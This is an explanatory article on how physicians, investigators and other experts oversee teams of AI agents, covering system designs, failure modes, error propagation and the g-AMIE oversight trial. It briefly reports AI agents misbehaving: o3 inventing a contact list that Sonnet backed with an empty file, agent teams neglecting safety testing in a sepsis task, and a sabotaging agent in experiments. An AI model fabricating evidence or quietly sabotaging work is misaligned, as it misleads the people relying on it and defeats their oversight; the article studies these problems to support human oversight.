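# How Domain Experts Oversee Teams of AI Agents

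## What does it mean for an expert to oversee a team of AI agents?

An AI agent team is a group of AI programs that each do part of one task. In medicine, finance and computer security, these teams gather facts, draft documents and check one another's drafts. A qualified person, such as a physician, fraud investigator or security analyst, supervises the team and is responsible for the result. Expert oversight means reading what the agents produced, deciding whether it is right, and correcting or stopping it where it is wrong. The expert acts as a practitioner of the field and usually did not help build the software.

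*ATRIA* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Hong, Lee and colleagues wrote the paper on behalf of MedicalAI, the South Korean company that makes the system. After a clinician uploads a recording, a coordinating agent routes the task but does no medical work. An analysis agent runs the company's ECG models on the recording, takes measurements such as heart rate, and writes a structured list of findings. A report agent drafts a report from the list, and the software links each section of the draft to the findings behind it. A review agent then flags any statements in the draft that the findings do not support.

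In one demonstration, the review agent flagged advice to repeat tests for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, because the material contained neither a troponin result nor the guideline that the draft referred to. It also flagged a sentence about the QTc interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to recharge between beats. The sentence called 444 milliseconds borderline and gave cut-offs of 450 for men and 460 for women. The agent marked it as partly supported because the findings included the measurement but not the cut-offs. Neither flag shows whether the medical claim is correct. The troponin advice may be sound, and a physician would have to notice that the QTc sentence calls 444 borderline even though it is below both cut-offs, an error unrelated to missing sources.

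The clinician then takes over and can ask for evidence, revise a statement or add information. In another demonstration, the user attached blood results with a slightly raised troponin. The analysis agent ran again, and the report agent rewrote only the affected sections, adding a warning that recent injury to the heart muscle could not be excluded. Whoever signs the finished report is responsible for all of it, including the sentences that no agent flagged. Hong and colleagues report four such demonstrations but no trial with clinicians, so the case shows how the work is divided but not how well people do their part.

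### The parts of an agent team

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. A workable definition is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and deciding what to do next. Several agents working on one task form an agent team, or multi-agent system.

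An agent's role consists of its instructions and its tools, and the tools limit it more firmly. An agent told not to update a patient's record might still do so, but only if it has a tool for updating records. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes three modules that share the same tools for reading documents, asking for clarification and forwarding work. Each module also has one writing tool of its own. One module's tool saves an overview of communications, another's saves a draft for a meeting of cancer specialists, and the third's saves the status of a patient's follow-up.

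The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and merges the results. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing the task. An orchestrator can give a subordinate agent the authority to search a database, but people remain accountable for what happens next.

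A trace is the record of what the agents said, did and passed to one another. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reproduces one from a team that answers benchmark questions. A lead agent sets up the team and starts four other agents in a single turn, giving each written instructions. A solver sends its answer and reasoning to a verifier, which passes them to a writer. The trace is evidence of what happened in that run, but it does not guarantee that the verifier will do its job in the next one. Agents may see much less than the trace contains. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott et al., 2026) reports that agents in some teams pass on their full reasoning at each step, while those in others pass on only the final result.

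Builders divide work among several agents partly because a single agent performs badly when it has too many tools. Renney and colleagues cite evidence that performance often declines beyond 8 to 12 tools, though stronger models may well change that limit. Separate agents are also easier to test and replace, and running only the agents a case requires saves money. Two other reasons matter more to the overseer. Builders can give each agent only the permissions its part requires, and dividing the work into stages gives the overseer something to inspect between them. If a single model reads the ECG and writes the report in one step, any misreading enters the report before anyone can check it. Only tests on the task concerned can show whether dividing the work also produces better results.

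### How builders arrange the agents

In a pipeline, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes one for patients with acute abdominal pain. One agent requests examinations and laboratory tests for up to ten turns, another interprets the values (a white cell count of 15,000 becomes "high"), and the last ranks the possible diagnoses. By default, the overseer sees only the ranking. To learn which tests the first agent never requested, the overseer has to look back through the earlier agents' outputs.

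A checker at the end of the pipeline changes what the overseer sees first. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system for diabetes screening, a panel sits between the generated report and the patient's raw data. It stays folded when every check passes. When a check fails, the panel opens and shows the report's claim beside the recorded fact. The paper demonstrates this with a planted claim that fasting glucose was rising when the record showed it was stable. The physician then accepts or overrides the result. The design saves time on clean reports, but it also steers the physician's attention, because an error the checker misses appears under the heading "Verified".

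An orchestrator that directs specialist agents suits cases with different needs. Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator prepares patient summaries for molecular tumor boards, the meetings at which oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and geneticists agree on a cancer treatment. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demo* that the orchestrator selects the agents for each case and keeps a record of their intermediate results. Clinicians work with it in a group chat, where they can also address an agent by name. The overseer receives a merged document and can question the specialist agent behind a given part. Blondeel and colleagues tested only the patient-history agent, working alone, so they did not measure what gets lost when the agents' results are merged.

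In a debate, agents argue for competing answers, and a vote or a judging agent decides between them. A moderated conversation is similar but less adversarial. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes five agents that review order sets, the standard bundles of tests and drugs hospitals use for common conditions. One agent criticizes the content, two look up evidence, another verifies the medications, and the last summarizes the suggestions. A manager agent chooses who speaks next and sends each agent's output to the rest. The disagreements may be the most useful part of such an exchange for an expert, but a summary can easily leave them out.

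Other teams work in tiers, with supervising agents above other supervising agents. Renney and colleagues built such a team for customer emails at a British utility. The agents sort each email, look up the customer's record and draft a reply, and an employee turns this "silver" draft into the "gold" version that goes out. Tiers also suit escalation, which means passing a case to a more capable or more accountable reviewer, human or AI. The overseer at the top then sees only the cases that lower tiers pass up, and misses any difficult case that a lower tier mistook for an easy one.

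### When oversight happens

Professions that train juniors already have rules about who may draft, who must sign and when to call for help, so designers of agent systems borrow freely from them. In accredited American hospitals, a trainee may write the discharge summary, but the responsible clinician reviews and authenticates it. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes agents that draft and correct clinical summaries, cites this rule as a motivating example. The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a trainee, bears none of the responsibility for a bad note.

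An expert can supervise AI agents at the same five moments when a senior physician can supervise a resident. The physician can agree on a plan with the resident in the morning, watch at the bedside, require a call before a certain step, read the note that evening, or review a sample of charts at the end of the month.

| Form of oversight | When it happens | What the overseer can still change |
|---|---|---|
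| Planning before the run | Before the agents start | The goal, the steps, the tools and permissions |
| Real-time supervision | While the agents work | The next step, or whether the run continues |
| Approval gate | At a point where the agents must wait | Whether the proposed action goes ahead |
| Asynchronous review | After a finished stage, before it takes effect | The result |
| Later audit | After results have taken effect, usually on a sample | Future runs, and sometimes a remedy for past ones |

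Oversight that happens before the agents start work is easy to miss. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers watched the runs and reviewed the output, but they did much of their work before any code existed, when they configured the agents and worked out plans with them. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them knew the technology far better than a typical physician or investigator would. The interviews show that these forms of oversight exist in practice, but not how common each one is in a clinic or a bank.

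Real-time supervision gives the most control in theory, but it scales worst. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the American standards body NIST, when launching an initiative on agents in February 2026, recognized that meaningful real-time oversight of long-running processes is impossible in practice. Approval gates are the usual compromise. IMDA recommends them before high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as making a payment or deleting data, and when an agent does something unusual. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter control over actions that can't be undone, so an agent may draft an email fairly freely but should face tighter control over sending it.

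Asynchronous review lets experts check the agents' work on their own schedule. The trial in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) used it to separate the physician's review from the taking of the patient's history. A later audit takes the least time per case but comes too late to affect the case itself. Audits can also be used to check the overseers. IMDA suggests tracking how often overseers reject or modify an agent's action, since a very low rate may mean that they are approving without reading. It may also mean that the agents are good, and the only way to find out which is to check the approved cases.

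Builders often reduce this range to two phrases: a human "in the loop" approves or interrupts, and a human "on the loop" only watches. These phrases leave out a lot, including what people mean by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities devoted to AI agents and found "human control" prominent in both. In one community it meant permissions and limits on what an agent can do, while in the other it had more to do with trust and who is responsible for an agent's words.

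### Who counts as the overseer

The overseer is the domain expert who supervises the agent team and is responsible for its result. The user, who sets the task, may be someone else. For example, a clinical assistant can request a patient summary that an oncologist will later rely on.

At the accounting and consulting firm PwC in Singapore, the people who use AI agents also oversee them. IMDA describes how the firm divides responsibility for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. An in-house development team writes the prompts, chooses the model and maintains the safeguards. A technology risk team advises on controls, and a "use case owner" is accountable for whether the application is appropriate. The subject specialists who request the drafts check them for accuracy and completeness and approve them before anyone relies on them.

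The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the European Union's AI Act, similarly distinguishes the provider of a high-risk system, the deployer that uses it and the people assigned to oversee it. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that it is still unclear how they apply to an orchestrator that delegates to other agents. In any case, the overseer depends on both the provider and the deployer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers should give overseers interfaces that help them keep understanding what is going on, and that deployers should provide training, rotation and ways to maintain professional skills.

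An AI agent that reviews other agents' work is still part of the team the expert oversees. In *AgenticSum*, a correcting agent usefully deleted an unsupported "history of car accidents" from a patient summary, but it also changed "inability to throw up" to "inability to alleviate nausea", which is a different complaint. A clinician who reads only the corrected summary would not know that the agent had replaced one complaint with the other.

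### Three conditions for oversight to have any effect

A signature is weak evidence that anyone exercised control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They say a person needs four things to do this: the power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. For an expert overseeing a team of agents, power and knowledge mean being able to see what matters, judge it, and change the outcome.

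An overseer must be able to change the outcome, so a person who can only observe does not qualify. Neither does a person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to object in an organization that routinely ignores objections. Lacking power also seems to affect how people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash. This does not establish that they understood less.

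Judgment takes knowledge of the field and the self-control to stay attentive while applying it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that the mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats the overseer's motivation as depending partly on how designers shape the job. Another threat to judgment is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Two rates measure how well an overseer judges. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer detects and corrects. The false-correction rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer changes for the worse. A reviewer who rewrites everything might have a high catch rate but also a high false-correction rate.

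Seeing what matters is the condition that a team of agents most directly makes harder to meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons. More agents produce more actions and messages, so there is more to read. Their interactions are also spread across the team, so reading any one agent's output may not explain the result. Both problems affect fan-out, the number of agents or agent teams that one person can supervise at once. Tomašev and colleagues compare fan-out to a manager's span of control, which varies with the goal and the field. Their standard is how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

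## How do mistakes arise in a team of agents, and why are they hard to see?

A team of agents can go wrong because one agent makes a mistake, such as misreading a laboratory value. It can also go wrong because of how the agents interact, even when each does its own part acceptably. An overseer who checks every agent's output may find the misread value and still miss a fact that no agent passed on.

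In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed a taxonomy of such failures by closely reading 150 traces. They then used a language model to apply it to more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. The taxonomy's 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faulty design, such as a badly specified role; misalignment between agents, such as one agent withholding information from another; and inadequate checking of the result. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of failures. That share describes the sampled frameworks, so a hospital's or a bank's agents could fail in different proportions.

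Later research has examined more closely how these failures unfold and found some that don't fit neatly into the taxonomy. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, agents making a joint forecast settled on a midpoint between their estimates, a behavior that matched no single failure mode.

### An error passed on at a handoff

A wrong figure becomes harder to spot as agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with a team of four agents that writes financial analyses. The first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% annual increase from it, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The fourth approves the analysis as well reasoned because it has no access to the company's filings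 and can check only whether the text is consistent with itself.

To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output, across 140 questions about company filings. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at each stage, also without the filings. It flagged 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, 60% in the second's, 53% in the third's and 51% in the last's. Most of the drop came when figures were turned into calculations and then into prose. GPT-4o is an old model, and the best model they tried caught 87% at the first stage. But any reader without the filings faces the same difficulty, because a dollar amount that is 13% too high can look normal, even though an absurd percentage stands out.

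An agent that receives another agent's output may pass on an error, correct it, or override an answer that was right (*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked these outcomes in a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Most of the errors that no agent repaired began with the planner. This is partly because all three agents answered each multiple-choice question, and a question that was too hard for all of them counted as the planner's error.

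Barrak also tested a stricter handoff, in which the software validates each agent's output and passes it on in a fixed format. With three copies of a Claude Sonnet model, accuracy rose from 61% to 98% on programming questions but stayed at about 80% on logic questions. A fixed format seems to prevent mistakes in passing work along, but it can't supply reasoning that the agents lack.

### Information that no agent passed on or asked for

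*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a summary that is accurate but has no departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent misstated anything it had been told. If the handoff had been a form with a required field for the airport, the empty field would have stopped the booking.

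That example is hypothetical, but agents show the same habit in experiments. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted descriptions of failures by teams of agents on puzzles such as mazes, crosswords and seating plans. In 109 of the descriptions, agents had made moves in a cube puzzle without confirming its layout. In another 64, they had stated incorrect counts without checking them. The agents could have asked one another but made assumptions instead.

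Omissions are especially hard for an overseer to notice because there is no false sentence to question. In the abdominal pain pipeline described earlier, a physician could notice that the decisive test was missing only by working out independently which tests the case needed.

### Agreement that rests on one source

In mid-2025, four AI agents spent four days looking for a contact list that did not exist. They were in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recounts, OpenAI's o3 had invented a list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, even though people repeatedly told them it did not. The agents' agreement looked like independent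 confirmation, but they were all relying on o3's invention.

Agents can also make the same mistakes without communicating, because their models learned similar things in training. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models therefore does not necessarily give a team more independent opinions.

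Shared errors weaken the case for letting agents vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

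Builders can make agents show the evidence behind their agreement. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that advise on brain tumor cases and enter every claim in a shared ledger with links to the evidence. The ledger rejects circular support, where a claim ends up as evidence for itself. On 360 test cases, the rate of unsupported agreement was 13.2% when the agents chatted freely and 2.5% in the full system. Removing only the ledger raised the rate to 7.9%, so the ledger accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half presumably comes from the rest of the system, which includes a critic that looks for contradictions and false consensus. The test cases came from public data and written vignettes, so the rates might differ on real patient records.

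### A specialist that the other agents outvote

Even when one agent has better information than the rest, the team may not use it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. The "experts" in the title are AI agents, and no human specialist took part.

In two of the tasks, taken from research on human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire at sea. In a third, they ranked candidates for student body president. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it all the information needed for the correct ranking. They compared the team's error with the expert's error when it worked alone.

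The teams' error was 56% larger than the informed agent's on the sea task, 79% larger on the Moon task and 99% larger on the election task. Telling the teams which agent was informed made little difference on the first two tasks and reduced the gap to 74% on the third, so identifying the informed agent was not the main difficulty. These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are both small and now old.

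The transcripts suggest that this happens because agents compromise with the informed agent instead of deferring to it. In one Moon task discussion, the other agents wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The informed agent objected that the crew would be on the lit side of the Moon and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the informed agent did better. The gap also grew as teams went from two agents to four and eight.

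Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard AI benchmarks. Here the "expert" was whichever agent did best on a given question, so it changed from question to question.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, not told who was strongest | Team, told who was strongest | At least one agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
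| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline losses, from 6.3% to 41.1%, compare the uninformed teams in the third column with the ideal in the last one. No actual agent reached that ideal, which would require knowing in advance which agent to trust on each question. The uninformed teams scored one or two points below the best single model on four benchmarks and about ten points below it on MATH-500. Teams that were told which agent was strongest on each question usually beat the best single model, but a working team would rarely have that information. Without it, discussion added cost, did not improve on the best member, and lost many correct answers that some agent had.

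When the researchers told an agent to sabotage the ranking tasks, the teams' results barely suffered, probably because averaging diluted its influence as it does an expert's. Builders who want agents to defer to a specialist would lose some of this protection, so they have to be sure that the specialist deserves the deference. The overseer sees only a list with the heating unit in eighth place, and can't tell that the one informed agent had good reasons to put it lower.

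### Checking that every agent leaves to another

People in groups often do less to prevent harm than they would alone, because someone else might act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for a similar effect in teams of agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

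The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17.

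To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed harmful results, and whether any tried to fix them. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than a single agent. Coders tended to stay within their assigned modules even when they saw a problem elsewhere, which is reasonable for one coder but leaves nobody looking after the whole program. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, which shrank to 4 when the analysis accounted for the three behaviors.

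That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, though it isn't proof. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviors, so something else could have influenced both the behaviors and the results. The evidence from the recommender is much weaker, because the same three behaviors explained only about 16% of the single agent's advantage there, and that share was not statistically significant.

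Several obvious remedies did not reliably work:

- Adding a group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.
- Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow coder or the manager. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems did not change this.
- Telling every coder to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system also failed, as did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

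The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, and to name one coder as safety lead with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average catch rate by 32 points, putting them slightly above the single agent. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15, but each was less consistent across models when used alone. The lead restored testing and fixing, while the specification seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. On the recommender, the combination recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

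A similar pattern appeared when agents wrote consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead helped teams running on Opus 4.1. All the models came from one company, so other companies' models may respond differently. Higher safety scores also meant higher costs by design, so a hospital would still have to decide whether the added safety was worth the cost.

The most useful result for an overseer is that ordinary review failed, since they might otherwise be reassured by a record showing that a reviewer approved every module. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole, because some failures arise only from how the components interact.

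### How small error rates add up

Suppose four agents work in sequence and each does its part correctly in 97% of cases. If their errors are independent, all four are correct in 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, about 115 contain at least one fault. A checker that catches and repairs 80% of the faulty cases fixes about 92 and leaves about 23, or 2.3% of the total.

This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the checker never spoils a sound case. If it spoiled just 1% of them, it would add about nine faulty cases, for a total of 32. The agents' errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the agents tend to fail on the same difficult cases, fewer cases go wrong overall, and only 30 in 1,000 do in the extreme where all four agents fail on exactly the same ones. But a checker is also most likely to get those cases wrong.

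A checker built on the same model as the agents is especially likely to share their mistakes. If a model gave a wrong answer because it had learned something false, it will probably judge that answer correct when checking it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. The odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting a wrong answer divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own answers.

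The checker in the example misses 20% of faulty cases, which corresponds to odds of 0.25. If that is its performance on another model's errors, multiplying the odds by the ratios of 2.3 to 8.5 gives a miss rate of 37% to 68% on its own model's errors. The number of faulty cases left would rise from 23 per 1,000 to between 42 and 78. The ratios come from image questions, so these figures show the possible scale of the problem and do not predict how a particular team would perform.

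Using a different model as the checker helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models also tend to accept wrong answers from models in the same family, and that strong reasoning models gained the most from a checker of another family. But models from different companies share many errors too, which limits the benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models overlapped in 37% to 46%, so a different model added only somewhat more new findings. Comparing claims with the original records avoids the problem more directly, because the records do not depend on any model's judgment.

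### What the final document hides

A faulty run often looks like a successful one. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that runs with errors often finish without an error message. Even a correct answer may come from a process that will fail on the next case, because teams can adopt and correct errors in different ways and still arrive at the same result (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026).

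Even people who have the complete trace can disagree about where a mistake happened. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds independently looked for the step at which each failure occurred, and all three chose the same step in 74% of cases. A physician or investigator working under time pressure would probably find the task harder.

Singh and Pawar tested whether the timing of a check matters, using a simple program that compares the figures in a text with reference values. With no check, 60.7% of the errors they had planted remained in the final report. A check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks after each handoff reduced it to 16.2%. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

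The experiment does not quite support that conclusion, because the final check could flag errors but could not get them corrected. In a separate test, a similar program still detected 67% of the planted errors in the last agent's output, compared with 92% in the first agent's. A human overseer who compares the final report with the sources and can send it back might therefore do much better than the 58.4% figure suggests. An overseer without the sources is in the same position as GPT-4o at the last stage, which missed about half of the errors.

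A report with more errors can score higher for quality when the evaluator cannot check it against the sources. Reports from the team with checks at every handoff contained far fewer errors than those from the team with only a final check, but they scored lower for quality, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The evaluator judged whether each report was consistent with itself and could not see the filings. It therefore penalized reports in which an agent had removed a wrong figure without adding the correct one, but could not penalize a consistent report that relied on a false number.

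An overseer who sees only the final document can still catch contradictions, implausible claims and conclusions that do not follow, and may know the field well enough to notice a question the agents never asked. But the overseer needs the source records to find a figure that is plausible but wrong, and some record of the agents' disagreements to learn that a specialist agent objected and was outvoted. The overseer should count several agreeing agents as one opinion until there is separate evidence behind each agent's view.

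It also helps to check the work before the agents finish. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the check after the first agent caught 75% of the planted errors, and two further checks raised the total only to 77%. But the researchers had planted every error just before that first check. Real agents also make mistakes in later calculations and conclusions, so an overseer who verifies the initial facts still has to check how the other agents used them.

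## What happens when physicians oversee AI agents?

g-AMIE is a team of AI agents that takes a patient's history by text chat and then hands the case to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient. Google developed it in 2025 from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research system for medical conversations. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because the agents may not give patients individual medical advice. In a trial with actors as patients, the overseeing physicians approved nearly every message that g-AMIE drafted, but their edits lowered the quality of its diagnoses more often than they raised it.

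### How g-AMIE divides a consultation

g-AMIE's three agents run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that is now several generations old. The dialogue agent interviews the patient in three phases. It first asks about the main complaint and the patient's history, updating a summary of the case before each new question. When it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. It then gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.

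The guardrail agent checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* defines such advice as a patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation (such as a drug, test or lifestyle change). If the agent finds any, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts per turn. The dialogue agent also has instructions to avoid giving advice, but patients often ask for it, and a model trained to be helpful may provide it. When one actor asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

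People do not fully agree on what counts as advice. Three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations with 80% agreement. The model behind the guardrail agent reached about 96% accuracy, measured against the labels of the two students who agreed with each other most.

The note-writing agent then produces a SOAP note, a standard format with sections for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. The agent writes the first two sections from the transcript, uses them to write the other two, and then drafts a message to the patient. In one case, the agent missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, which is typical of gallbladder inflammation, and so listed that condition as a less likely diagnosis.

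### The review screen

Google designed its review screen, called the clinician cockpit, with 10 outpatient physicians who had 6 to more than 30 years of experience. Each physician joined an hour-long call and spent half of it answering questions about how they take over a patient's care and half designing the screen they would want. The researchers asked them to think of the AI as a resident who checks in by text before finishing a visit. All 10 wanted the SOAP format, which they knew from their training, and access to the full conversation. They also wanted to be able to edit the notes.

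The finished screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the draft before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Having the transcript next to the note makes some errors easy to check. For example, a physician who doubts the gallbladder reasoning can look up what the patient said about the pain.

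After the trial, the researchers interviewed seven of the physicians who had used the screen. The physicians found the choice between sending a message and asking for a follow-up too narrow, and suggested other options, such as calling the patient directly, scheduling tests or referring the patient to emergency care. They also found the editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing office at once. g-AMIE often put everything the patient had reported into one long paragraph, and the physicians would have preferred bullet points.

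### The trial

The researchers tested g-AMIE alongside two groups of clinicians. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a member of each group. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were barred from giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. British guidance expects a physician assistant to diagnose or manage the condition independently in only half of the scenarios.

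Another 20 primary care physicians acted as overseers. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and all had supervised clinicians before. They reviewed the cases on the screen without knowing who had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Nineteen other physicians then rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

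| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Raters judged the overall quality after review favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
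| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE withheld advice about as reliably as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The early-career physicians found it harder, which is understandable, since giving advice is a normal part of their job. One told a pregnant patient with epilepsy, before any review, to have blood work done because it was important to adjust the dose. Only one rater judged each conversation, and some cases were ambiguous. For instance, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The raters found no conversation in which g-AMIE definitely gave advice, compared with 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for the physicians.

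g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs on each scenario's checklist, covering 64.2% of them on average, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. A good clinician would not ask about every sign on such a list, so full coverage was not the aim.

These results do not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice. The clinicians were not used to interviewing patients by text without giving advice, and the researchers had not trained them to do it. The researchers think the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The diagnostic accuracy figures may also be biased, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model g-AMIE runs on, scored the diagnoses. However, it compared each diagnosis with a known answer, which limits the room for bias, and the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

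Physicians spent about 40% less time overseeing one of g-AMIE's cases than physicians in an earlier study of AMIE spent on a full text consultation. That comparison spans two studies, and the time saved over an ordinary spoken appointment could be smaller because typing may slow a consultation down. Within the trial, physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

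### What the overseers' edits changed

The overseers thought about 40% of the note sections and messages needed clinically significant edits, whoever had written them. But when independent raters compared g-AMIE's diagnoses before and after editing, they found that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 (21.7%), and made no difference in the other 43. Edits improved 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so the overseers had less to correct and could more easily make them worse.

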